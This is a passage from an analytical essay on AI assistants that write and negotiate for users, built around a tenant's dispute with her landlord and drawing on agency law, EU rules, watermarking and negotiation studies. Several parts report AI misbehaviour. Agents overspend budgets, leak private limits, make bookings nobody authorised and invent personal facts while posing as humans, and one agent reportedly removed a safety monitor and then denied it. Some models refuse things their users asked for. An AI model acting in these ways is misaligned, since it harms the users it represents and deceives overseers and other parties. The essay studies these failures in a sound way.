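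| Court papers that a litigant signs | The facts and legal claims, and perhaps the absence of a lawyer | Partly, since the law may be beyond the litigant | Disputed |
| Court interpreting | The witness's meaning and manner | Rarely | Visible interpreter, no changes |

A landlord reads a tenant's complaint to find out what is wrong with the flat and what she wants. If she understood and approved the letter, he can learn both from it. He has no more right to know that an assistant drafted it than to know that a neighbour did.

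Suppose she applies for a job as a copywriter, and the employer asks applicants to write a covering letter unaided. The letter is a sample of her work, so hiding the assistant's part in it would mislead the employer about her skill. An apology is harder to classify. If she has flooded the flat downstairs, the neighbour wants to know that she is sorry, and the effort she put into the apology is part of the evidence that she is.

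A user can therefore make an assistant's words her own by adoption, meaning informed acceptance. Her audience still has a claim to know about the help if they don't already expect it and reasonably take authorship as evidence of more than her acceptance, such as skill, effort, sincerity or independence. Those expectations can change. If landlords come to assume that AI wrote every fluent complaint, they will stop treating fluency as a sign that a tenant is educated, much as few people now assume that presidents write all their own jokes.

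### What a person must know to ratify

Agency law lets you accept what someone else has already done in your name. This is called ratification, which Section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

Strictly, ratification covers only acts that have already happened. It would apply if a human agent wrote to the landlord without permission and the tenant later approved the letter. If the tenant reads a draft and sends it herself, there is nothing to ratify. But courts have worked out what a person needs to know before accepting another's act, and their answer suits drafts too.

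DeMott explains in *Ratification* that, to ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts and assent to something specific. Open-ended assent is ineffective, and ambiguity counts against ratification. Her example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured motorist's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that he had thereby accepted the settlement. The court held that this did not clearly amount to ratification and that the facts needed more investigation. Nothing in the papers he had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would mean approving what his lawyer did.

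The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* likewise calls for a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

Ratification is also usually all or nothing. As DeMott explains, most legal systems won't let a principal keep the attractive parts of a deal and drop the rest at the third party's expense, because the third party never agreed to the partial deal. By contrast, a tenant reviewing a draft letter can keep the demand for a repair and delete the deadline, which is a good reason for an assistant to show her the letter before sending it.

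### Whether skimming is enough

A tenant who skims a draft letter to her landlord and decides to send it may not know the material facts, which include anything that affects what the landlord will believe about her position. If the assistant added "Please reply by Friday", she needs to know that she is setting a deadline.

Careful reading protects people better against additions that strengthen a letter than against omissions that soften it. She would see the date if she read the whole letter, but to notice an omission she would have to remember her own request well enough to know what was missing. A user who rambles through six complaints may not spot that the letter makes only five.

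The law doesn't always protect people who choose not to look. The American Law Institute describes a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement, in which a company was not held responsible for what its agent had done. The company didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A company that ignored such information would have been in a weaker position. Section 8.06 of the Institute's text also lets a principal who consents to disloyal conduct indicate that she doesn't want to know certain facts. By analogy, a user who says "I don't need to see it, just send it" has given up some protection. But she presumably assumes the letter will say roughly what she asked for, so she hasn't agreed to a different one.

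Unlike the assistant, the landlord can't see how quickly the tenant read her letter, so he may reasonably treat it as hers. According to DeMott, even in ratification, a principal who appears to have accepted an act may be unable to deny it once a third party has relied on that appearance.

The assistant's developer has no such excuse for a change that the assistant didn't mention. American law makes a similar distinction for human agents. If a principal has to ratify an agent's unauthorised act to avoid a loss, the agent is still responsible for it. Suppose the assistant sends a letter that is too harsh, and the tenant stands by it because a retraction would make her look unreliable. She has accepted the letter as far as the landlord is concerned, but she hasn't agreed that the assistant was right to write it.

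Skimming is therefore enough when the letter follows her instructions, since she already knows what it should say, but she may miss a change that nobody has pointed out. A short note above the draft, such as "I added a reply date and took out 'crook'", would usually solve this, because she can take it in even while skimming.

### Drafts that change the user's mind

A user's approval is also a poor check if the assistant has changed what she thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants' writing leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards.

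*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises later research on such assistants. The same suggestions shifted participants' attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they appeared as static text. Most participants didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that warned writers edited AI paragraphs no more than unwarned writers did.

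The researchers in those experiments had told the assistant to take a side, but Rahman and colleagues told theirs not to recommend an action or advocate any values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, most of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

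Compared with the control group, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal values than to social ones. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It came mainly from self-enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power. By the third round, in which nobody used AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' advice also retained words and ideas from their own chats. Their opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values shifted, so users who think an assistant is neutral may not be much safer from its influence.

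The effect faded, which is reassuring, but a user can send a letter before that happens. Suppose the tenant talks through her options with an assistant, and the conversation makes her think more about what she is owed. She might then approve a harsher letter than she would have wanted that morning, and honestly say that it expresses her view.

The experiment didn't test this. Participants were advising strangers, and they wrote the advice themselves instead of approving a draft. An earlier study that Rahman and colleagues describe found no change in people's moral judgments after neutral chats, although those chats were unrelated to the dilemma. People also change their minds when they write without AI, and the tenant may have good reasons for changing hers. But if the only test is whether she agrees with the finished letter, an assistant could pass by persuading her. Comparing the letter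 with what she said before drafting began would reveal the change, and she could then say whether she meant to make it.

### Accepting a text without feeling that it is yours

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues reported two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used a language model to produce personal texts. Participants generally didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of what the model wrote, yet they tended not to name the model as an author in public. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. They were also more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human than to an AI.

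Larsen's participants felt a similar distance from emails that they agreed with. This discomfort doesn't prevent adoption. The tenant can think a letter sounds nothing like her and still mean everything it says, just as a minister can mean a dull speech written by civil servants. Conversely, she might feel proud of a letter because she typed the request, and never notice that it overstates her position.

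A weak sense of ownership could still cause trouble later. If she barely remembers the letter, she may be confused when the landlord rings on Friday with the requested reply. Draxler and colleagues didn't study whether people remember such texts or keep the promises in them. A user who has supplied a rough draft will probably do better.

### How recipients react

People often mind when they learn that a friend had help with a personal message. Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei (2023) asked 208 adults to imagine writing to a close friend and getting a supportive reply. Some learned that the friend had used AI to improve the reply. They thought the friend had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it than people whose friend had written alone. Help from another person had similar effects. People therefore seem to object less to the use of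 AI than to a friend handing over something they should have done themselves.

In experiments by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), people who used AI-suggested replies wrote more positively, and their conversation partners felt closer to them. But people who thought their partner was using such replies rated that partner less favourably. A user might therefore do best by using AI without disclosing it.

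Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found the same incentive to hide AI use in workplaces and other settings. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), they report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI earned less trust than people who didn't. Hiding AI use is still risky, because people earned even less trust when someone else revealed it.

These reactions show what recipients care about, but they don't prove that every user has a duty to disclose. If the landlord trusts the tenant less because AI wrote her complaint, he is mistaken, since her radiators are just as cold either way. A general duty would also be hardest on people who depend on the help.

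The apology to the neighbour downstairs is different, because effort is part of what it conveys. The assistant can help the tenant say she is sorry and offer to pay for the ceiling. It shouldn't add "I have spent all evening trying to find the right words" if she has spent two minutes. That would be a false statement about her effort, which the neighbour is likely to value. The assistant could instead suggest that she add a sentence of her own or apologise in person.

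### What European law requires

Some audiences now have a legal right to be told about AI use. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, a July amendment postponed the requirement to mark AI output (European Union, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). That grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so all the duties below are now in force.

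| Duty under Article 50 | Who must comply | Does it cover the tenant's letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting directly with AI | The provider of the AI system | No, if she properly reviews the letter and sends it herself |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | The provider of the AI system | Generally yes for a letter written from notes, no for corrected spelling |
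| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Organisations and people using AI professionally | No |

The answers in the last column follow guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July. These are a first interpretation, which courts could reject. Under the guidelines, the first duty doesn't cover messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation. An AI agent that deals with people directly must tell them that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

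The labelling duty has an exception that resembles adoption. Suppose a tenants' union publishes an AI-written guide to a new heating law on its website. It must label the guide unless two conditions hold: a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts.

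Approving the guide after a quick look would not satisfy the exception. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* does not count superficial or purely formal checks, such as correcting the spelling, as review. Under the guidelines, any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exception, so the union can't approve the guide and then have a model "improve" it. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

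The act doesn't require this much of the tenant. It exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes, and the Commission doesn't regard private correspondence as published, even when it is professional. That seems right, because a private letter reaches one reader, who can write back with questions. The standard for review still usefully describes what skimming lacks, which is an examination of the text's substance that lets a person answer for it. Someone who has only checked that the text reads well may not know what it claims.

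### Marks that reveal AI help

The marking duty applies even to private letters, because it falls on the company that provides the assistant. It exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission treats grammar correction and minor polishing as exempt, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. A request to "make it more professional" could be exempt or not, depending on how much the assistant changes.

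Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains one method of marking text, which the company is introducing worldwide. A language model often has several suitable next words and picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The text reads just as naturally, but anyone with the key can check whether the sequence of words fits the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

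Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams might put an AI signature on press releases that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted. Anthropic replies that proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own word choices for the watermark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result will carry the watermark, even though the Commission lists AI translation among the exempt uses. The tenant could therefore write her whole complaint herself, have Claude translate it, and send the landlord a text that tests as AI-generated.

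Short letters may escape detection altogether. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that drafters of the EU's code of practice discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with major providers because watermarking could harm the quality of very short texts. The faithful letter to the landlord has 37 words, well below that threshold.

Even a detectable watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. It also doesn't show whether the user read the letter or agreed with it. A landlord who wants to know whether the tenant will "probably" leave, as the letter says, would learn more by asking her.

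## Speaking live, without the user's review

The tenant can read a letter before her assistant sends it to the landlord. If the assistant phones him instead, he hears each sentence as the assistant says it, so she can't first strike out a deadline or put back a missing "probably". She can rely only on what she tells the assistant beforehand and what it reports afterwards.

Companies already sell assistants that make such calls. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that dispute bills by phone, call small businesses for prices and book restaurant tables. Li works for one of the sellers, Pine AI. Li and Shi argue that training a model to help whoever it is talking to backfires here, because the model is talking to the landlord while representing the tenant. The tendency that makes chatbots agree too readily with users would make them give in to an opponent.

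### Forming a mandate

An assistant that can't show its user a draft needs to understand more fully what she wants and which decisions she is keeping for herself. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they would buy or sell and at what price. A Claude agent for each person then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way.

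The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews had often produced little detail, and he had no chance to intervene.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs. Guessing would have matched about half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for five minutes, and attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about people. That accuracy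 is good enough for choosing a free book, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the tenant would prefer a quick repair or a larger refund.

An agent can also treat a request as permission to do more than the user asked. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) relays a report about an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, wants permissions to be specific, so that access to an inbox doesn't include permission to send emails from it. By the same reasoning, if the tenant lets her assistant ask when an engineer can come, she hasn't given it permission to agree to anything in return.

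### Setting limits

Suppose the tenant asks the assistant to phone the landlord, get a date for the repair and ask for money for the cold days. As before, she hopes for £200 but would accept £120. The assistant could fail her by accepting less than £120, revealing that she would accept £120, or settling for £120 too soon.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy cars, electronics and property from one another in simulated negotiations. Each buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price and reject anything over budget. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, GPT-4.1 in 2.2% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. Buyers also had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many disclosed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then demanded that amount, even when it was above the list price, and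 some buyers paid it.

Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some of that gap exists because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't buy without a discount. Still, the tenant would be wise to give the assistant both figures and explain that £120 is a last resort.

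These models are old, but newer ones also leak private information. Li and Shi gave 13 models private instructions and had another party pressure them. In their example, a woman asking $15,000 for her car would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent to hide both her minimum and her eagerness to sell. The agent fails if it reveals the $12,000 minimum or says she seems "pretty motivated", since the buyer will then hold out for a lower price.

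Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. As a group, they leaked a withheld fact in 12% of trials on the original scenarios and 18% on newer ones. Three others failed in more than half of trials, almost always by refusing things their own users had asked for. Neither special prompts nor further training eliminated the trade-off between leaking and refusing. An assistant that protected the tenant's £120 by refusing to discuss money at all would also fail her, because she had asked it to get her some money.

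Even an assistant that never mentions the limit can give it away. As *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) explains, an opponent can infer a limit from the size and timing of an agent's concessions. Suppose the assistant halves its distance from £120 each time, asking for £200, £160, £140 and then £130. The landlord sees concessions of £40, £20 and £10, and can work out where they lead:

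200 − (40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + …) = 200 − 80 = 120

The paper's remedy is to add carefully chosen randomness to the offers. This made opponents' inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

### A delegate that attends meetings

In a live conversation, somebody will eventually ask about something the user never mentioned. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem with CAPA, a system that takes an absent person's place in a meeting. CAPA has a profile of the person and a briefing of points they might make, and it keeps a running record of the topic, decisions, open questions, people's positions, points already covered and whose turn it is to speak.

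CAPA separates deciding what to say from phrasing it. One module, the Controller, decides whether to speak. Three helpers assess how relevant each briefing point is, whether someone has already made it, and who would be expected to speak next. If the Controller decides to speak, it must choose a specific claim or question, which a second module, the Generator, then phrases in the absent person's style.

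O'Driscoll and McGreal wanted a similar division between meaning and form, but they wanted the principal to decide the meaning. Here, software decides both. The separation still makes errors easier to trace. If the Controller selected "she will probably leave" and the Generator said "she is leaving", someone checking the record could see that the Generator had dropped "probably".

The Generator's instructions tell it to convey "EXACTLY" the content it receives and not to embellish, but this comes second in a strict order of priorities, after sounding like a real person in a real meeting. The Generator could therefore drop a hedge that makes a sentence slightly awkward.

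Khan and colleagues tested CAPA on transcripts of 137 recorded meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control. They built each profile from the first 60% of a meeting and tested CAPA on the rest, at 1,126 moments when the person it represented had made a substantive point. CAPA earned credit if it made the same point within five turns without inventing or repeating anything. The researchers compared CAPA with a simpler delegate that worked from the transcript alone.

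| Result | Transcript-only delegate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Made unsupported claims | 1.5% | 0.6% |

In one meeting, someone asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons. The simpler delegate stayed silent because nobody had addressed the interface designer directly. CAPA suggested putting the lights around or inside the buttons, as the real designer did next.

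CAPA recovered twice as many points, but it also spoke without earning credit twice as often. Some of those attempts were late, some made a different point from the one in the briefing, and some made the right claim but left out a qualifier, such as the tenant's "probably". Leaving out a qualifier could be worse for her than silence, because she can still make a point her assistant missed, but she may struggle to take back a promise.

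The test was also easier than a real meeting in some ways. The recordings continued unchanged whatever CAPA said, so nobody could question it or act on its words. The system put together the absent people's briefings from earlier transcripts, and those people hadn't approved them. Language models did most of the scoring, although they agreed fairly well with human judges on a sample. On 20 of the meetings, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more of the points than GPT-4o (70.9% compared with 53.7%), but it made unsupported claims 5.6% of the time, while GPT-4o made none. GPT-4o also needed about 11 seconds on average to decide and respond, which would be a long pause in a phone call.

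### Exact content from a hidden speaker

The Generator also has instructions to role-play a human and never reveal that it is an AI. This can conflict with the instruction to convey exactly the supplied content. Suppose a colleague asks the interface designer's delegate, "Have you tried the prototype yourself?" and the briefing has no answer. Answering yes or no would invent a fact, while saying "I'm standing in for her, so I'll have to ask" would reveal that the designer isn't the one speaking. The delegate could change the subject, but the colleague would still think the designer had heard the question and dodged it.

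In Project Deal, an agent arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog made up details about its own life. It explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, and mentioned a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that Claude did this because it was playing a human online. People refer to their own lives in conversation, so an agent needs facts the user never supplied to imitate a person convincingly. Even the Generator's suggested phrase "As I mentioned earlier" would be false if the delegate had been there earlier but the user had not.

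In their ethics statement, Khan and colleagues say that live use would require explicit, recurring consent from everyone present, and they list impersonation as a possible misuse. Once everyone knows about the delegate, there is little reason to hide it. The instruction could instead require the Generator to avoid mentioning briefings and modules in the meeting, and to answer honestly if anyone asks who is speaking. European law already requires AI agents that deal with people directly to identify themselves.

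The delegate also needs a way to consult its user. CAPA can stay silent, answer a question or volunteer a point, but it can't ask the absent user anything. Human agents often say "I'll check and get back to you", which is usually the right answer to an unforeseen question.

### Making a commitment

An assistant speaking live can correct a clumsy answer more easily than it can undo a hasty commitment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for imaginary customers, and other agents represented the businesses. When several offers arrived, the customers' agents took the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and seldom took the third. The researchers calculated that this gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

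When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, the value that customers received fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These were mistakes in choosing, because the customers' needs were fixed and explicit and the agents didn't have to work out what a real person wants.

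This habit would benefit a landlord who makes a quick offer on the phone, because his is the only offer available. Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyer agents kept haggling after the seller had stated a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

An assistant should therefore close a deal only on terms that the user has described. If the other side adds a new kind of term, the assistant has no actual authority to accept it, however good the price. It can discuss the term "subject to her agreement", which keeps the talks going and makes clear to the landlord that he doesn't have a deal yet.

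### What a weaker model costs

While Project Deal's real market was running, Anthropic secretly ran three others with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

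People hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.05 out of 7 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, where 4 was the balanced midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. These were volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading small items with colleagues, so the losses could be larger among strangers. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more against a strong seller, and weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less against a strong buyer.

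Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference in Project Deal. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. The agents followed instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a weary cowboy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. Both findings could be true if what people ask for matters more than the negotiating style they request. The tenant would probably gain more by naming £200 than by telling the assistant to be tough.

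### One model on both sides

Claude represented both the buyer and the seller in every Project Deal trade. A lawyer who did that would have to consider Rule 1.7 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on concurrent conflicts of interest. A conflict exists if representing one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's own interests or duties to someone else will materially limit their work for a client.

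The lawyer may go ahead only if the law allows it, the clients are not making claims against each other in the same proceeding, and the lawyer reasonably believes that each client will get competent and diligent representation. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even then, under the comments, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic", but may do so if their interests are generally aligned.

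The tenant and landlord might happily share an assistant to schedule the engineer's visit, but they shouldn't share one that knows both her £120 minimum and the most he would pay, because using either figure would hurt the person who confided it.

Two separate copies of a model representing opposite sides are harder to judge. If they share no memory, neither has access to the other side's secrets, so they resemble two lawyers at one firm. Rule 1.10 generally extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm, partly because colleagues share information and income. Copies of a model share habits even when they share no information. If the model tends to settle halfway between two offers, a landlord who opens with a very low offer will gain from that habit in both copies. The developer may also want quick deals that make its product look successful.

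When the same model represents both a landlord and a tenant, the developer should keep the two conversations separate and tell both users that the same model is on the other side, so that either can choose another. The developer can also test for leaks by raising the landlord's secret maximum, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the tenant's agent starts asking for more. Banning the arrangement entirely would be impractical when a few models serve most people.

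### Reporting back

After the call, the assistant has to tell the tenant what happened, and it can distort the landlord's position as well as hers. Suppose the landlord says, "I could probably do £200." If the assistant reports that he offered £200, it drops "probably", the same word she wanted to keep in her own letter. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often misread moderate opinions as strong ones, so an assistant could realistically make this mistake.

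A report of only the result would also hide a poor performance. In Project Deal, people could see their prices and still didn't notice what Haiku had cost them. The tenant needs to know what the landlord offered, what the assistant conceded, and what it said about her. A transcript lets her check the summary, though few people will read one after every call.

Some users may not learn for months that something went wrong. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and a landlord could find a new tenant in that time. In a simulated crisis that EqualAI ran for executives, the fictional company's records lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent had done.

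### The landlord's £200

The assistant phones about the repair and the money for the cold days. The landlord says, "I'll give her £200 if she promises to stay."

An agent that checked only the number would accept, because £200 is well above the tenant's minimum and exactly what she hoped for. But she set her £120 minimum as compensation for nine days without heating, and to get the landlord's £200 she would also have to give up her freedom to leave. He hasn't said whether "stay" means another month or another year, or whether the rent will go up. If she has told him that the assistant handles everything to do with the flat, its acceptance might bind her through apparent authority.

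The assistant could say:

> I'm an AI assistant calling on behalf of your tenant. I can't promise that she'll stay, but I'll give her your offer today. How long would she have to stay, and at what rent? Would you pay the £200 for the days without heating even if she doesn't promise to stay? When can someone come to fix the heating?

The question about paying without the promise is within her mandate because she asked for money for the cold days. Other replies would be harder to justify.

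| Possible reply | May the assistant say it? |
|---|---|
| "She'll probably leave when her lease ends unless you fix the heating." | Yes, if she wants him to know |
| "She'd take £120 for the cold days." | No, it reveals her limit |
| "I'm sure she'll say yes." | No, she hasn't said so, and it weakens her position |
| "She's already found another flat." | No, it is false |
| "Agreed." | No, she hasn't authorised the promise |

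The landlord may say that the offer ends when he hangs up. The assistant can ask him to hold while it messages the user. If she doesn't answer, it should let the offer lapse. She might lose £200, but he may well repeat the offer tomorrow, and accepting it could commit her to a year in a flat she wants to leave.

Suppose he answers the questions and gives her until Friday. The assistant could report:

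> He offered £200 if you promise to stay for another 12 months at the same rent. I didn't accept. I asked if he would pay it without the promise, and he said no. He thinks an engineer can come on Thursday but hasn't confirmed it. I didn't tell him you would take £120. He wants an answer by Friday.

If she replies, "Tell him I'll probably stay," the assistant can pass that on, but it must keep the "probably" and make clear that she hasn't made the promise he wants to pay for.

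## What published model specifications say about speaking for users

Whether an assistant keeps the tenant's "probably" depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. Published model specifications include OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent advice on writing such documents.

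OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is the eighth since May 2024, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

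Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Microsoft's document is a draft. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company had not yet used it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

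### Five values and an order of authority

OpenAI organised its new Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises.

| Value | What OpenAI means by it | What it might mean for the tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | Ask for a prompt repair and keep "probably" |
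| Minimising harm | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences | Refuse to write a threat of violence |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Tell her about an added deadline |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Explain the risk of withholding rent and let her decide |
| Care | Attend to the people affected, follow relevant social and professional norms, and do reliable work | Keep invented facts out of a letter the landlord will rely on |

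OpenAI's Model Spec treats faithfulness as fundamental. The model should work out who is trying to achieve what, rather than only read instructions literally. This is close to agency law's approach to a principal's instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) started from three goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's licence to operate. As late as August 2026, it had a chapter on style that included an instruction to be warm. OpenAI has now dropped most of its style rules and lets users' preferences decide instead. This may help a tenant who wants her letter to sound curt, since a model with a standing instruction to be warm could easily make the letter warm too.

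The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of OpenAI's cuts, such as a section on loving humanity, were not stylistic, but he finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He describes both as principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

When instructions conflict, GPT follows an order of authority with five levels. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. OpenAI can vary System rules by product or by the user's age, but developers and users can't change them. Developers can change Developer rules, and users can override User rules by explicitly saying so. Context alone can override a Guideline. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at this lowest level, to give users freedom and avoid paternalism.

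This order matters when the user reaches the model through another company's product. Suppose again that a letting platform has told its assistant to keep tenants' messages to landlords positive. The platform is the developer, so its instruction outranks the tenant's request for a firm letter. In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving developers this latitude by arguing that developers who set overly restrictive rules would be less competitive. But competition helps only if customers notice the restriction, and a tenant may not notice it when she gets a pleasantly worded letter. The value of honesty at least gives GPT a reason to tell her that it has kept the letter positive.

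Anthropic's constitution deals with this problem more directly. It recognises Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users as Claude's principals. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against its users. By default, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An operator could therefore limit Claude to repair requests, but an instruction to secretly weaken those requests would be hard to reconcile with the constitution.

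When an assistant writes to a landlord for a tenant, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the landlord give it orders. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information. In OpenAI's 2025 specification, quoted text and tool outputs had no authority by default, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks. If the landlord replies, "Please confirm that her repair can wait," the assistant should tell the tenant what he asked and not confirm it unless she agrees.

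### What the user said and what she might regret

The new Spec addresses softening most directly in a passage about an angry email. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally, or tries to win immediate approval, will let users down in situations they didn't anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own.

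OpenAI wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reconsider. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email, and GPT can raise this when appropriate. But it may not treat its prediction of the user's response as "a decision the user has already made".

Under this passage, GPT can warn the tenant about calling the nine cold days "a joke", as a frank lawyer would. But if it removes the phrase without telling her because it expects her to calm down by morning, it has acted on a decision she hasn't made.

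The words "when appropriate" leave GPT to judge when a warning is useful and when it becomes nagging. The passage also covers only softening based on predicted regret, so it wouldn't stop a model from adding caveats out of habit. When GPT-6-astra added caveats in Liao and colleagues' tests, it probably wasn't predicting that the scientists would regret their claims.

Another example in the Spec covers users who have asked for protection from their own impulses. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who once told GPT not to let them order sweets impulsively now wants a lava cake. Placing the order immediately would ignore the earlier request, while refusing outright would give it too much weight. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether they would like to wait before deciding. GPT could ask the tenant the same question about her draft if she had once said, "Don't let me send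 anything rude," but otherwise she shouldn't have to justify her tone.

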